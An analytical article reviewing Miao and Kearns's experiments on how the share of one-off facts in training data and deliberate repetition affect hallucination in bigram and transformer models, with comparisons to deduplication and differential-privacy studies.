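The sweep over monofact rates gives a second rough estimate. If we counted the extra copies as training data, about 250 of the 4,000 monofacts in a sample with 80% monofacts would stop being monofacts, and the sample's total would grow to 5,312. The monofact rate would fall from 80% to 71%. At the slope Miao and Kearns found in their first version, fabrication would fall by about five points. The comparison is loose because the copies are not independent draws, but this estimate is also far below 22 points.

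Random variation in the generated text is too small to explain the difference, since each model generated 5,000 statements and a measured rate near 45% therefore has a standard error of only 0.7 points. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent repetition that gave each chosen fact ten copies in a bigram model's count tables. It also found a smaller effect, only a "modest, nonmonotonic decrease".

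### Counts or probabilities

Adding the 1 to probabilities instead of counts would easily explain the halving. The PNAS article describes the procedure using counts. The pseudocode in the first version is less clear, because its main routine refers to transition counts but its normalising routine labels its inputs as probabilities.

A monofact with a unique first item has a starting count of 1 and a starting probability of 1/5,000. Adding 1 to the count doubles it, whereas adding 1 to the probability has the same effect as adding 5,000 to the count. With 312 picked statements, the starting probabilities add up to 313 before normalisation, and the picked statements account for just over 312 of that total. The altered model would begin with a picked statement 99.7% of the time, compared with 12% if the program added 1 to the counts instead.

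Later steps change less, but still a good deal. After a director with two films, each year has a probability of one half. Adding 1 to one of them gives 1.5 and 0.5, or three quarters and one quarter after normalisation. For the invented sample of 2,500 pairs, the hallucination rates are:

| Statements picked | Adding 1 to counts | Adding 1 to probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 312 | 49.1% | 26.6% |
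| 2,500 | 47.2% | 37.5% |
| 5,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Adding the extra weight to probabilities nearly halves fabrication at the first setting, k = 312, and the rate then climbs back as k grows. A model that starts almost every statement from 6% of the records is also badly calibrated, so miscalibration would jump at k = 312 and return to its old level by k = 5,000, which is the pattern Miao and Kearns reported. Adding the weight to counts produces a shallow dip in fabrication that is deepest near the middle of the range.

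The return to the baseline doesn't distinguish between the two procedures. If every statement is picked, a transition's probability rises from c/C to c/C + c, which is the old probability multiplied by 1 + C. That factor is the same for every successor of an item, so it cancels out when the program normalises.

The published descriptions do not establish which procedure produced the results, and only the program that made the plots could do so. The match in the invented sample's table is a strong hint but not proof, because that sample is much simpler than the film records, which overlap in several places. Non-random selection or an error elsewhere in the program could also have enlarged the effect.

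If the program added to probabilities, fabrication still fell, but counting 6% of the examples twice had little to do with it. The model would fabricate less because it had almost stopped generating statements about the other 94% of its training data, which is close to the copying that the theorem already allows. If the program added to counts, the film records must for some reason be far more sensitive to small changes than the estimates here suggest. The transformer experiments avoid this ambiguity because Miao and Kearns repeated the actual training examples in them.

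## Varying the share of one-off facts in transformers

Bigram models fabricate only by splicing, but missing mass can cause fabrication directly in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer gives at least a little probability to almost any text, including a birthday for a person it has no information about. In the first version of their study, Miao and Kearns tested transformers by putting the facts into a prompt. In the PNAS article, they dropped that experiment and trained models on the facts instead.

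### Invented statements in a prompt

The prompt experiment used Gemini, Google's family of language models. Miao and Kearns listed more than 1,000 invented statements in the prompt, including repeats, and asked Gemini for more. They ran each setting 100 times. When the number of copies of each statement followed a Pareto distribution, Gemini fabricated more often as the monofact rate rose from 10% to 90%. With a Gaussian distribution, the monofact rate stayed between 70% and 90%, and fabrication showed no relation to it.

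The parts of each statement were random strings, so nothing Gemini had learned in training could help it, and almost any new statement would be false. If each true statement pairs one five-letter string with another, for example, a given string has 26⁵, or about 11.9 million, possible partners, and only one is right. Gemini could realistically produce a true statement only by copying it from the prompt, so the hallucination rate here is the share of its output that is new. With other data, new statements can be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, a model trained on records of materials generated real materials missing from its training data as well as false ones, and both became more common as the monofact rate rose.

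The Kalai–Vempala bound formally applies to the prompt experiment too, because it covers any method that turns a sample of statements into probabilities for the next one, including giving Gemini a list. A good forecaster of the next line would use the Good–Turing estimate, which puts the probability of a new statement close to the monofact rate. If Gemini continued the list this way, it would fabricate more at higher monofact rates, as it did in the Pareto runs.

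The result is still weak evidence about trained models. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to the training objective, which rewards a model for matching the distribution its data came from. Gemini's weights did not change in response to the invented statements, so that argument gives no reason to expect Gemini to be calibrated on them. The statements also remained in the prompt while Gemini wrote, so it did not have to memorise them.

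The request was ambiguous. Someone who shows a list and asks for more usually wants new items of the same kind, so inventing strings is the right response. A list full of repeats suggests that more repeats are welcome. Fabrication may therefore have risen with the monofact rate because the list changed how Gemini interpreted the request. The sample was also small, at 1,000 statements. With δ at 0.05, this makes the sampling term in the bound 0.17, so at a monofact rate of 10% the lower bound on fabrication is negative even for a perfectly calibrated model.

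The narrow range of rates may explain why the Gaussian runs showed no relation, as it may for the bigram models. The lists also differed in how often they repeated statements. If all statements are about equally frequent and 70% of 1,000 lines are monofacts, roughly 250 of the remaining 300 lines belong to statements that appear twice, and hardly any statement appears more than three times. A Pareto list with 10% monofacts can repeat some statements dozens of times, which makes them much more obvious candidates for copying.

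### Ten thousand biographies

For the PNAS article, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four models from 2019, meaning they took pretrained models and trained them further on new data. The models were Google's T5-small and T5-large and OpenAI's GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, all tiny by today's standards. T5-small has about 60 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the two large models have about 770 million each. The T5 models are encoder-decoders, in which one part of the network processes an input text and another part produces the output. The GPT-2 models are decoder-only, like most current language models, and simply continue a text.

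The training data came from the 10,000 invented biographies that Das and Srivastava also used. Miao and Kearns drew each of the seven attributes, from name to employer, from a list of options. The lists varied greatly in length. There were 100,000 names but only 174 majors, so majors recur across many biographies, while most names belong to one person.

To turn the attributes into text, they chose at random among four template variants. In one variant, a person "was born on" a date, and in another, the person's birthday "is" that date. The model therefore has to handle some variety in wording, though the facts stay the same.

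The attributes are arbitrary facts, and the four models knew nothing about these people beforehand, although they already knew English from pretraining.

Miao and Kearns sampled the biographies according to Pareto distributions, as they had done with the film records. Each training set had 10,000 examples, and the monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. A Pareto shape parameter of 1.5 gave a rate of 27.65%. They then trained the models to minimise the standard loss for next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one:

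loss = −(1/|S|) × the sum, over all texts in S and all tokens in each text, of log g(token | the tokens before it)

Here S is the training set, |S| is its size and g is the model's probability. A biography with ten copies appears in the sum ten times, so it has ten times as much influence on the loss as a monofact.

### Scoring what the models wrote

Miao and Kearns measured the hallucination rate on biographies that the model wrote freely. To measure prompted inaccuracy, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthday is", and checked whether its most likely completion was true.

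Prompted inaccuracy and hallucination rate can differ a lot. Suppose a model gets each of the six attributes after the name right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its prompted inaccuracy is 5%. But if one wrong attribute makes a biography false, only 0.95⁶, or 74%, of its biographies are true, so its hallucination rate is 26%. Conversely, a model that has learned one very common biography and writes nothing else never hallucinates, but it fails nearly every prompt about anyone else.

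Prompts that contain only a name can also have more than one right answer. If Miao and Kearns drew names independently from the list of 100,000, about 950 of the 10,000 people would share a name with another person. This affects prompted inaccuracy more than free generation, where the rest of the biography shows which person the model is describing.

Miscalibration is harder to compute for free text than for film records. Miao and Kearns define it as before, with logarithmic bins. They know the source's probabilities because they set the frequencies themselves, but the model's probabilities are difficult to compute. A transformer gives a probability to each exact text, so the probability of a biography is the sum over all its possible wordings. Nobody can list every biography the model might write, since names and majors alone combine in 17.4 million ways. The PNAS article leaves the evaluation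 protocol to its supporting information.

Logarithmic bins make an estimate from samples possible. The bins are narrow, so the model's probabilities within each one are all close to their average. The full formula therefore comes within 0.03 of a simpler one that needs only the bin totals:

miscalibration ≈ ½ × the sum, over all bins B, of | p(B) − g(B) |

To find p(B), one can compute the model's probability for each true biography, sort the biographies into bins by that probability and add up their source frequencies. To find g(B), one can have the model generate many biographies and count the share that falls in each bin. Different wordings of a biography have to count as one statement, because otherwise a model that merely uses one template more than others would look miscalibrated about the facts.

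### Fewer monofacts, less fabrication

Miao and Kearns recorded the hallucination rate, miscalibration, the empirical divergence and prompted inaccuracy every five training steps, and plotted the curves for T5-small at four monofact rates. Data with fewer monofacts led to faster learning, less fabrication and better accuracy, and they report consistent results for the other three models. When describing the results, they give the direction of these effects but not the hallucination rates the models reached, so the sweep provides no slope to compare with the one they found for bigram models.

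Agreement across the four models matters because they differ in architecture and the largest is about 13 times the size of the smallest. Splicing is also a less plausible explanation for this result than for the bigram one. A transformer can use all the preceding text, so it can keep to one person's biography even after naming a major that other people share, although a poorly trained one may still mix people up.

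Four rates are too few to establish the shape of the relation. The PNAS article lists rates of 15.5%, 27.65%, 31.4% and 99.8%. If these are the four plotted, there are no data between 31.4% and 99.8%, where fabrication could rise steadily or level off early.

### The 99.8% sample

The theorem requires independent draws, and 10,000 independent draws from 10,000 biographies cannot produce anything like 99.8% monofacts. With equal frequencies the expected rate is about 37%, as for the film records, and unequal frequencies only lower it. (A biography with probability p in the source contributes p(1 − p)^9,999 to the expected rate, which is largest at p = 1/10,000.)

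The three lower rates are below this ceiling. For a shape parameter of 1.5, independent draws would give about 29%, close to the reported 27.65%. To reach 99.8%, the source would have to contain about five million equally frequent biographies.

Miao and Kearns must therefore have used a larger source for the top rate or drawn the sample in some other way. The simplest possibility is that they used almost every biography once. In that case, no more than about 20 of the 10,000 biographies were missing, and the missing mass was about 0.2%. The Good–Turing estimate, on which the bound depends, would be 99.8%, but it is valid only for independent draws.

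If they built the sample that way, facts missing from the training data explain almost none of the fabrication at the top rate. The model would have seen nearly every true biography and fabricated because it had not learned them well enough. A high hallucination rate there would seem to confirm the theorem but have a different cause. If they instead used a source of millions of biographies, the bound applies and this problem does not arise.

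### Repetition as a rival explanation

As with the film records, fewer monofacts in a sample of fixed size mean fewer distinct facts. They also mean more copies of each biography. For 10,000 examples, the limits are:

| Monofact rate | Distinct biographies | Average copies of each |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5% | at most 5,775 | at least 1.7 |
| 27.65% | at most 6,382 | at least 1.6 |
| 31.4% | at most 6,570 | at least 1.5 |
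| 99.8% | at most 9,990 | at least 1.0 |

Under a Pareto distribution the copies are also very unevenly spread, so the most common biographies get far more practice than these averages suggest.

Repetition is enough to explain the faster learning, which the theorem does not cover. Each copy of a fact gives training another chance to adjust the weights towards it. Miao and Kearns connect their result to earlier evidence that uneven repetition shortens the plateau before a model starts to learn individual facts.

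The number of monofacts can affect a network's training only through how often the network trains on each text. If we duplicate the whole training set, as in the bigram example, and halve the number of passes through the data, the network trains on each biography as often as before and should end up practically the same.

Repetition probably explains the better prompted accuracy too. The 2024 bound does not cover prompted answers, and the result depends on which people the prompts ask about. With 15.5% monofacts, the training data omits at least 4,225 of the 10,000 people. If the prompts covered everyone equally, a model trained on this sample could do little better than guess about those people, while a model trained on nearly all the biographies could in principle answer every prompt. Yet the sample with fewer monofacts gave better accuracy. Either the prompts asked about people in the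 training data, or the models trained on mostly one-off biographies were still far from learning them.

Repeated biographies may also have been more likely to match the prompt's wording. If Miao and Kearns chose a template separately for each copy, a monofact had a one-in-four chance of appearing with the phrasing that a given prompt uses, while a biography with ten copies had a 94% chance of appearing with it at least once. Some of the gain in accuracy could then come from training on the prompt's phrasing.

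Both explanations could apply to fabrication in free generation. The theorem's minimum holds for a calibrated model however long it trains. But the loss that Miao and Kearns minimised is computed only on the training examples, so a model that copies them has the lowest possible loss. More passes through the data should move a large enough network towards copying at any monofact rate, and the network copies repeated biographies sooner. When all runs have the same training budget, those with more repetition may therefore fabricate less just because they are closer to copying their training data.

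The curves over time offer a partial check because the monofact rate stays fixed along each curve as training continues. Miao and Kearns report that ordinary training kept improving accuracy slowly while fabrication stayed high. This is the best evidence in the experiment that something other than weak recall contributed to fabrication, and missing mass is a plausible cause. The evidence isn't decisive, because small error rates on single attributes add up to a much larger error rate for whole biographies, and the models may have been far from copying the training data when training stopped.

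Limited storage could be another reason why more distinct facts lead to more errors. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) studies models that judge whether a string is a fact, and defines a hallucination as confidently accepting a string that isn't one. In its theory, the probability of such errors depends only on how much memory the model can effectively use. In one experiment, a small transformer with 15,145 parameters, one for each fact, gave some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. T5-small has about 6,000 parameters for each of the 10,000 biographies, so it is unlikely to have run out of storage. But a short fine-tuning run may use only a small part of that capacity, because effective memory depends on training as well as size.

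A better comparison would change the monofact rate while keeping the number of distinct biographies and the average number of copies fixed. For instance, a set of 10,000 examples could contain two copies each of 5,000 biographies, for a monofact rate of zero, or 5,001 copies of one biography and one copy each of 4,999 others, for a rate of about 50%. Early in training, the second set might well produce less fabrication, because the model would soon learn the common biography and write it about half the time. This would reverse the relation that Miao and Kearns found, because so many of the copies are of one biography.

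## Repeating part of the fine-tuning data

Lowering the monofact rate in the biography samples also meant covering fewer people, so the sweep couldn't isolate the effect of repetition. Miao and Kearns came closer to isolating it by keeping a sample fixed and repeating some of its examples during part of the fine-tuning run. This transformer version of upweighting changes the training, whereas the bigram version edited a finished model's counts.

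### When the repetition happens

In normal training, the baseline, each example appears once per pass through the data. With late repetition, the model trains normally for two-thirds of the run, and then a random 5% to 30% of the examples appear five to ten times per pass. With early repetition, the extra copies come at the start and normal training follows.

The timing of the repetition matters because later training can undo its effect. After early repetition, the model has a long period of normal training to return to the original proportions. Late repetition acts on a model that has already learned most of what it will learn, with no later training to reverse the change.

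Repeating 5% of the data can greatly increase its share of training. If 500 of 10,000 examples each appear ten times, they make up 5,000 of the 14,500 texts in a pass, or 34%.

### The 40% result in T5-small

The best-known result comes from T5-small, trained on a sample with a monofact rate of 27.65%. Miao and Kearns began repeating 5% of the examples ten times at step 510. If that was two-thirds of the way through training, the whole run lasted about 765 steps. Miscalibration and the empirical divergence rose and stayed high, while the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. A relative fall of that size would take a rate of 50% down to 30%, for example.

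Prompted inaccuracy dipped slightly after step 510 and then settled near its earlier level, whereas in the run without repetition it kept falling slowly to the end. With repetition, the model therefore missed the accuracy it would have gained in the last third of training. Miao and Kearns describe this trade-off, but they also write that the method lowers hallucination without sacrificing accuracy. The claim about accuracy is true only in comparison with step 510.

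Miao and Kearns picked the repeated subset at random, although they call it targeted in their conclusion. Ramesh and colleagues likewise cite the 40% as an effect of "targeted miscalibration".

### Opposite results in GPT-2

The other models did not all respond in the same way. Compared with normal training, the hallucination rate changed as follows:

| Model | Late repetition | Early repetition | Both |
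|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | fell | little or no change | little or no change |
| T5-large | fell | little or no change | little or no change |
| GPT-2 medium | rose | fell | little or no change |
| GPT-2 large | rose | fell | little or no change |

In the GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced fabrication by 8–10%, far less than the 40% in T5-small. In the T5 models, it did not change the final hallucination rate but reduced prompted errors by 1–3%.

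Miao and Kearns suggest that early repetition helps a T5 model form general representations of the data, while late repetition reinforces examples it has already seen. They attribute the reversal in GPT-2 to attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text. T5's encoder processes each word using the text on both sides of it, while GPT-2 uses only the text that came before. They advise late repetition for encoder-decoder models and early repetition for decoder-only ones.

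Two families of models are limited evidence for that conclusion, because T5 and GPT-2 differ in more than attention. T5 was pretrained mainly to fill gaps in web text, and GPT-2 to continue it. Free generation may also have been a somewhat different task for each, since an encoder-decoder like T5 needs some input before it generates anything. Testing two sizes from each family shows that the pattern doesn't depend on size alone, but not which difference between the families produced it.

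The results of combining the two schedules are also odd. In GPT-2, the helpful effect of early repetition and the harmful effect of late repetition might cancel out. In T5, early repetition did not change fabrication and late repetition reduced it, so the combination should have helped. Miao and Kearns suspect that too much upweighting disrupts what the model has learned. Alternatively, the effect may vary a lot between training runs.

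Most current language models are also decoder-only, so the relevant results for them are the 8–10% reduction from early repetition and the increase from late repetition, not the 40% figure.

### Doses and costs

Miao and Kearns also varied the amount of repetition, combining three shares of the sample (5%, 15% and 30%) with three multipliers (1, 5 and 10) at monofact rates of 15.5%, 27.65% and 31.4%. They scored each setting on the reduction in fabrication, the increase in miscalibration and the computation required. The weights depended on the user's priorities, such as reducing hallucination or limiting computation.

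Samples with a Pareto shape parameter of 1.5, which have the 27.65% monofact rate, did well under several sets of weights. Fabrication fell by up to 38%, miscalibration rose by up to 17%, and training took 1.5 times as much compute as the baseline. At a shape parameter of 2.0, fabrication fell by up to 62% with 2.5 times the baseline compute. Independent draws at 2.0 would give about 33% monofacts, so these results probably come from the 31.4% sample. Repeating 15% of the examples five times in the final stage gave the best results for the compute used.

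The 62% is well above the "up to 40%" in the abstract, which presumably refers to settings with less repetition. More repetition can evidently have a larger effect, at least in some runs, but the downsides also grow quickly.

It is unclear whether "ten times" in the article means ten copies in all or ten extra copies. For 5% of the data, a pass becomes 1.45 times as long with ten copies in all and 1.5 times as long with ten extra. For 15%, the figures are 2.35 and 2.5. The reported compute figures fit ten extra copies slightly better, and they appear to be for a single pass. If only the last third of the run uses the repeated data and the number of passes stays the same, repeating 5% of the examples tenfold adds about 15% to the compute for the whole run. With a fixed number of steps, it adds no compute because the extra copies replace other examples.

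### What the significance tests compared

In their introduction, Miao and Kearns write that upweighting "reduces hallucination significantly in 6 of 8 configurations tested", with p below 0.01. In their results section, however, they test the miscalibration of each probability bin and the empirical divergence rather than hallucination. They compare each measure before and after upweighting with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. At the 27.65% monofact rate, the differences were significant in all eight configurations except those with a multiplier of 1.

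The two descriptions almost certainly refer to the same test. Three shares and two multipliers above 1 make six configurations, so a set of eight would include two with a multiplier of 1, which matches the "6 of 8". If a multiplier of 1 means that each example counts once, those two configurations repeated nothing and should not have differed from the baseline.

The tests show that repetition changed how miscalibration was spread across the bins, but not that fabrication fell. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of this kind doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, so a setting that increased fabrication could also pass it.

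Random variation in the generated text is unlikely to explain the T5-small result. Even if a model wrote only 1,000 biographies at each stage, a fall from 50% to 30% would be about nine standard errors. The GPT-2 reductions are less certain, because a relative fall of 9%, from 50% to 45.5%, would be about two standard errors with the same number of biographies. Neither calculation covers the variation between training runs, which depends on the order of the examples and on which 5% the program picks. Measuring that variation would require repeated runs with different picks.

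### The monofact rate of the texts trained on

Miao and Kearns calculate the monofact rate from the original sample, so their figure stays at 27.65% throughout, but the texts the model trains on after step 510 have a much lower rate.

The sample of 10,000 contains 2,765 monofacts. A random 5% is 500 examples, of which about 138 are monofacts. After the repetition those 138 facts appear ten times each, which leaves 2,627 facts that appear once. The nine extra copies of each picked example lengthen the list from 10,000 to 14,500 texts. The monofact rate is now

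2,627 / 14,500 = 18.1%

With ten extra copies instead of nine, the rate is 2,627 / 15,000 = 17.5%. In both cases, repeating a random 5% of the data cuts the rate by more than a third.

Very little of the reduction comes from turning monofacts into repeated facts. That alone would lower the rate only from 27.65% to 26.3%. Nearly all of it comes from the longer list, in which the same one-off facts are a smaller share. For any share s of the examples with d copies each,

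new monofact rate = old monofact rate × (1 − s) / (1 + s(d − 1))

At the 27.65% rate, the settings in the dose grid give:

| Share repeated | Copies of each | Length of a pass | Monofact rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1.20 × baseline | 21.9% |
| 5% | 10 | 1.45 × baseline | 18.1% |
| 15% | 5 | 1.60 × baseline | 14.7% |
| 15% | 10 | 2.35 × baseline | 10.0% |
| 30% | 5 | 2.20 × baseline | 8.8% |
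| 30% | 10 | 3.70 × baseline | 5.2% |

In the bigram sweep, the hallucination rate was roughly proportional to the monofact rate. If the same held for T5-small, a fall in the monofact rate from 27.65% to 18.1% would reduce fabrication by about 35%, close to the 40% that Miao and Kearns measured. The match is suggestive, but the bigram relation depended heavily on splicing and may not carry over to transformers.

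The same calculation applies to their proposal to repeat monofacts instead of random examples. If all 500 repeated examples were monofacts, the monofact rate would fall to 2,265 / 14,500 = 15.6%, not much below 18.1%. Choosing monofacts might still improve prompted accuracy, because the model would train more often on 500 biographies that it would otherwise process only once per pass.

### Why the theorem counts this as miscalibration

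The Kalai–Vempala bound doesn't justify saying that T5-small fabricated less because it trained on fewer one-off facts. Kalai and Vempala define the monofact rate on n independent draws from the source, and extra copies are not draws. Copying Ada's birthday nine more times adds no information about the residents whose birthdays are missing from the training data, so the missing mass stays the same. Putting 18.1% into the formula would lower the floor without justification, just as duplicating the whole training set would seem to lower it to zero.

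The bound applies to any training method, including this one, so the monofact rate in the formula stays at 27.65%. If the model fabricates less often than the minimum for a calibrated model, miscalibration must account for the difference.

However, the theorem's lower bound may not have mattered here. With 10,000 examples and δ at 0.05, a perfectly calibrated model must fabricate at least about 22% of the time (27.65% less a sampling term of 5.4 points). If T5-small's hallucination rate was above 37% before step 510, a relative fall of 40% left it above 22%. The theorem would then have allowed the whole improvement in a perfectly calibrated model, and would not have required the rise in miscalibration that was measured alongside it.

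Miscalibration also depends on which source the model is compared with. If the 500 picked biographies appeared in a source as often as they do in the altered training data, a model that matched that source perfectly would be calibrated to it but miscalibrated with respect to the original source. To that extent, "more miscalibration" and "fewer one-off facts in training" describe the same change to the data.

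Neither description explains the GPT-2 results. Late repetition lowers the monofact rate of the training texts by the same amount regardless of the model, yet it raised fabrication in GPT-2. A head start could plausibly explain the result of early repetition, since with a fixed training budget it could leave the model with better recall at the end. A head start cannot explain the increase under late repetition, for which Miao and Kearns offer only the difference in attention.

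### Writing about the same people too often

A model can also fabricate less just because it writes more often about the people in the repeated biographies. Miao and Kearns call this the most significant limitation of their method. They compare it to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified a single internal feature. They advise anyone who uses upweighting to check carefully which examples get the extra weight.

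This tendency could account for most of the 40%. Of the 14,500 texts in a pass, 4,500 (31%) are extra copies. Suppose T5-small learned to make these biographies 31% of its output, always reproduced them correctly and wrote the rest as before. Its hallucination rate would fall by 31%, but it would be no more accurate about anyone else.

Real models may reproduce repeated text more often than its share of the data would predict. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) measured how often models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters reproduced 100-character passages from their training data. Passages that occurred ten times were generated about 1,000 times as often as passages that occurred once, whereas a model that matched its data would have generated them only ten times as often. These results are for verbatim web text,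 so the factor of 1,000 won't apply to short biographies, but any more-than-proportional effect of repetition would push the reduction above 31%.

The accuracy results fit this explanation. If T5-small had learned more facts, it should also have answered more prompts correctly than the model without repetition. Instead, its prompted inaccuracy stayed flat while the other model's kept falling.

Miao and Kearns instead attribute the fall, as they did for the bigram models, to a shift in the model's confidence towards the repeated facts, which they contrast with simple memorisation. But when a model writes freely, being overconfident in a biography means writing it too often. Measuring the share of the output that consists of repeated biographies, and the hallucination rate in the rest, would help to separate better knowledge from a narrower choice of subject. If the rate in the rest didn't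 fall, the method would be of little use to someone asking about a person outside the repeated 5%.

Overproduction doesn't explain the GPT-2 result either. A decoder-only model that had just trained on the extra copies should also have written about those people more often and fabricated less.

### Should developers keep duplicates?

Miao and Kearns conclude from these results that deduplication, the routine removal of duplicate texts from training data, is not always beneficial. If repetition reduces hallucination, removing every repeat could make models less reliable. They argue that some deliberate repetition may be worthwhile, but they don't recommend leaving corpora as they are.

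The theorem supports this argument less than it seems to. In the invented town, deduplication cuts the ten training sentences to five, all monofacts, so the monofact rate rises from 30% to 100%. The missing mass is still 0.28, because no resident has disappeared from the data. Under the theorem, deduplication is part of the training method, so the formula still uses the original rate of 30%. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that the model will fabricate more after deduplication. If it does, the reason is that it had less training on each fact.

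Removing duplicate text can leave repeated facts in place. If one page says that Ada was born on 3 May and another says that her birthday is 3 May, a program that removes identical passages keeps both. If fifty websites reprinted a press release, the program removes the extra copies, and a fact that appeared only in that release becomes a monofact. Kalai and Vempala mention efforts to remove duplicates when they discuss why a corpus as large as the web might still contain facts that appear only once.

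In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on such data copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. After deduplication, models produced memorised text ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Duplicates can also distort evaluation when test texts appear in the training data, an overlap that affected more than 4% of the validation set in standard datasets.

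Deduplicating training data also helps protect privacy. Kandpal and colleagues compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on C4 and the other on a deduplicated version. The second reproduced about 20 times less of its training data, which makes it harder for an attacker to extract personal information. Repeating real people's biographies to reduce fabrication would weaken this protection.

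Repetition can also waste computing power. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web text. They took 90% of the training tokens from unrepeated documents and the other 10% from a pool that they repeated many times. Varying the size of the pool let them change the number of repeats without changing the total amount of repeated text.

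Repetition did the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats. For the largest model, this was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens, and the model predicted unseen text only as well as one trained without repetition using 67% as much computing power. Larger models reached the worst point after fewer repeats. If the trend that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted continued well beyond the sizes they tested, the worst number of repeats for a model with six billion parameters would be about ten.

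This doesn't contradict the T5-small result, because Chudnovsky and colleagues measured how well models predict new text and did not count false statements. A model that concentrates on familiar facts can fabricate less while getting worse at prediction, which is the trade-off the theorem describes. A lower hallucination rate may therefore come with worse prediction of new text, which neither the hallucination rate nor prompted accuracy on the training facts measures.

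Rewording the repeated facts may not avoid the problem. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), texts that differ in wording but share a meaning push a more capable model's weights in the same direction, so they can degrade its training much as exact copies do. Four differently worded biographies of the same person might give a small model such as T5-small some benefit that a larger model would not get.

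*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes deduplication as standard practice because it improves generalisation and reduces verbatim copying. Miao and Kearns accept that it has these benefits, but their evidence comes from fine-tuning on 10,000 short texts, where the experimenter decides how much to repeat. The duplicates in a web corpus are advertisements, quotations and boilerplate, which are not necessarily the facts a model most needs to practise. The experiments therefore support trying a measured amount of repetition after ordinary deduplication more than they support skipping deduplication.

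Miao and Kearns also warn that too much repetition could harm skills that depend on rules, such as adding 17 and 38 or counting the letter R in "blueberry". A model that memorises particular sums may be slower to learn how addition works. Experiments on the biographies can't test this, because the facts in them follow no rule a model could learn.

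## Adding random noise instead of repetition

Upweighting miscalibrates a model by making it overconfident in facts from its training data. Random noise also miscalibrates it, but tends to move probability towards statements that were not in the training data. Ramesh, Pruthi, Pillutla and Field compared the two in a September 2026 study of differentially private language models. In their bigram test, upweighting lowered fabrication a little and noise raised it, although the Kalai–Vempala bound treats both kinds of miscalibration the same way.

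### What privacy does to one-off facts

A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any single training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny probability that the guarantee fails. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise during training.

The guarantee limits what a model can learn from a monofact. Suppose one training example gives Carla's birthday. A model trained without that example can only guess the date and is right, on average, one time in 365. A private model trained with the example can be right at most e^ε times as often, or 0.7% of the time at ε = 1 and 2% at ε = 2.

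Each further copy of the example multiplies the factor by e^ε. With three copies at ε = 2, the factor is e^6, or about 403, so the guarantee no longer prevents the model from learning the date. At ε = 8, the factor is already 2,981 for a single copy. Strict privacy therefore rules out learning one-off facts but allows a model to learn facts that many examples repeat. It also prevents the model from avoiding fabrication by copying its training data, at least for monofacts.

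### Noise in the bigram counts

Ramesh and colleagues used invented facts that each link a person, a food and a place. Combining 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places gives 25,000 statements, and they chose 2,000 of these to be true. They gave the true facts Pareto-distributed frequencies, drew 200 training examples with replacement and fitted a bigram model. The model generated 3,000 statements, and they counted any statement outside the 2,000 true ones as a hallucination.

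For upweighting, they duplicated some of the training facts ten times each in the count tables, whereas Miao and Kearns had described a single extra count. For the comparison, they added Laplace noise to the count of every possible transition, including those that never occurred in the training data. Laplace noise is a random number, positive or negative, that is usually small and occasionally large. They then set any negative count to zero.

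Upweighting produced a modest decrease in fabrication that was not steady as the number of picked facts grew. Noise raised fabrication progressively as its scale increased. (With 200 training examples, the bound is too weak to constrain either result.)

A simplified example helps explain why upweighting behaved this way. Suppose all 200 training facts are different, with eight for each food. The model chooses the place from the food alone, so seven times in eight it continues with another person's record, and the resulting statement is usually false. The expected hallucination rate is about 77%. If 30 randomly chosen facts have ten copies each, the rate falls to about 62%. It rises to 70% with 100 facts copied and returns to 77% with all 200, because multiplying every count by ten leaves their proportions unchanged. The rate should therefore fall and then rise as more facts are copied.

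The noise does more damage because most of the counts start at zero. An average person appears five times in the training data, so at least 20 of the 25 foods never follow that person. The standard recipe sets the scale of the noise by dividing the sensitivity, the most that one example can change the counts in total, by ε. Ramesh and colleagues used a sensitivity of 3, so at ε = 1 the scale is 3. Once negative values are set to zero, noise of that scale adds 1.5 on average to each empty count, so a person with five real counts gets at least 30 spurious ones on average.

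With enough noise, the model picks foods and places more or less at random. Only 8% of the possible statements are true, so the hallucination rate approaches 92%, or goes higher if the noise also produces malformed statements such as two foods in a row.

### The same miscalibration with opposite effects

Miscalibration measures the size of a model's error but not its direction. In the invented town, the source gives the five recorded birthdays a total probability of 0.72 and the seven unrecorded ones 0.28. Three example models follow the construction Kalai and Vempala used to show that their lower bound cannot be raised. Each divides a set amount of probability evenly among the recorded birthdays and spreads the rest evenly over the 2,555 possible statements about the missing residents.

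| Model | Probability of recorded birthdays | Probability of unrecorded statements | Miscalibration | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 | 28% |
| Overconfident in recorded facts | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Spread over unrecorded statements | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 48% |

The second and third models are equally miscalibrated, but one fabricates 20 points less often than the calibrated model and the other 20 points more often.

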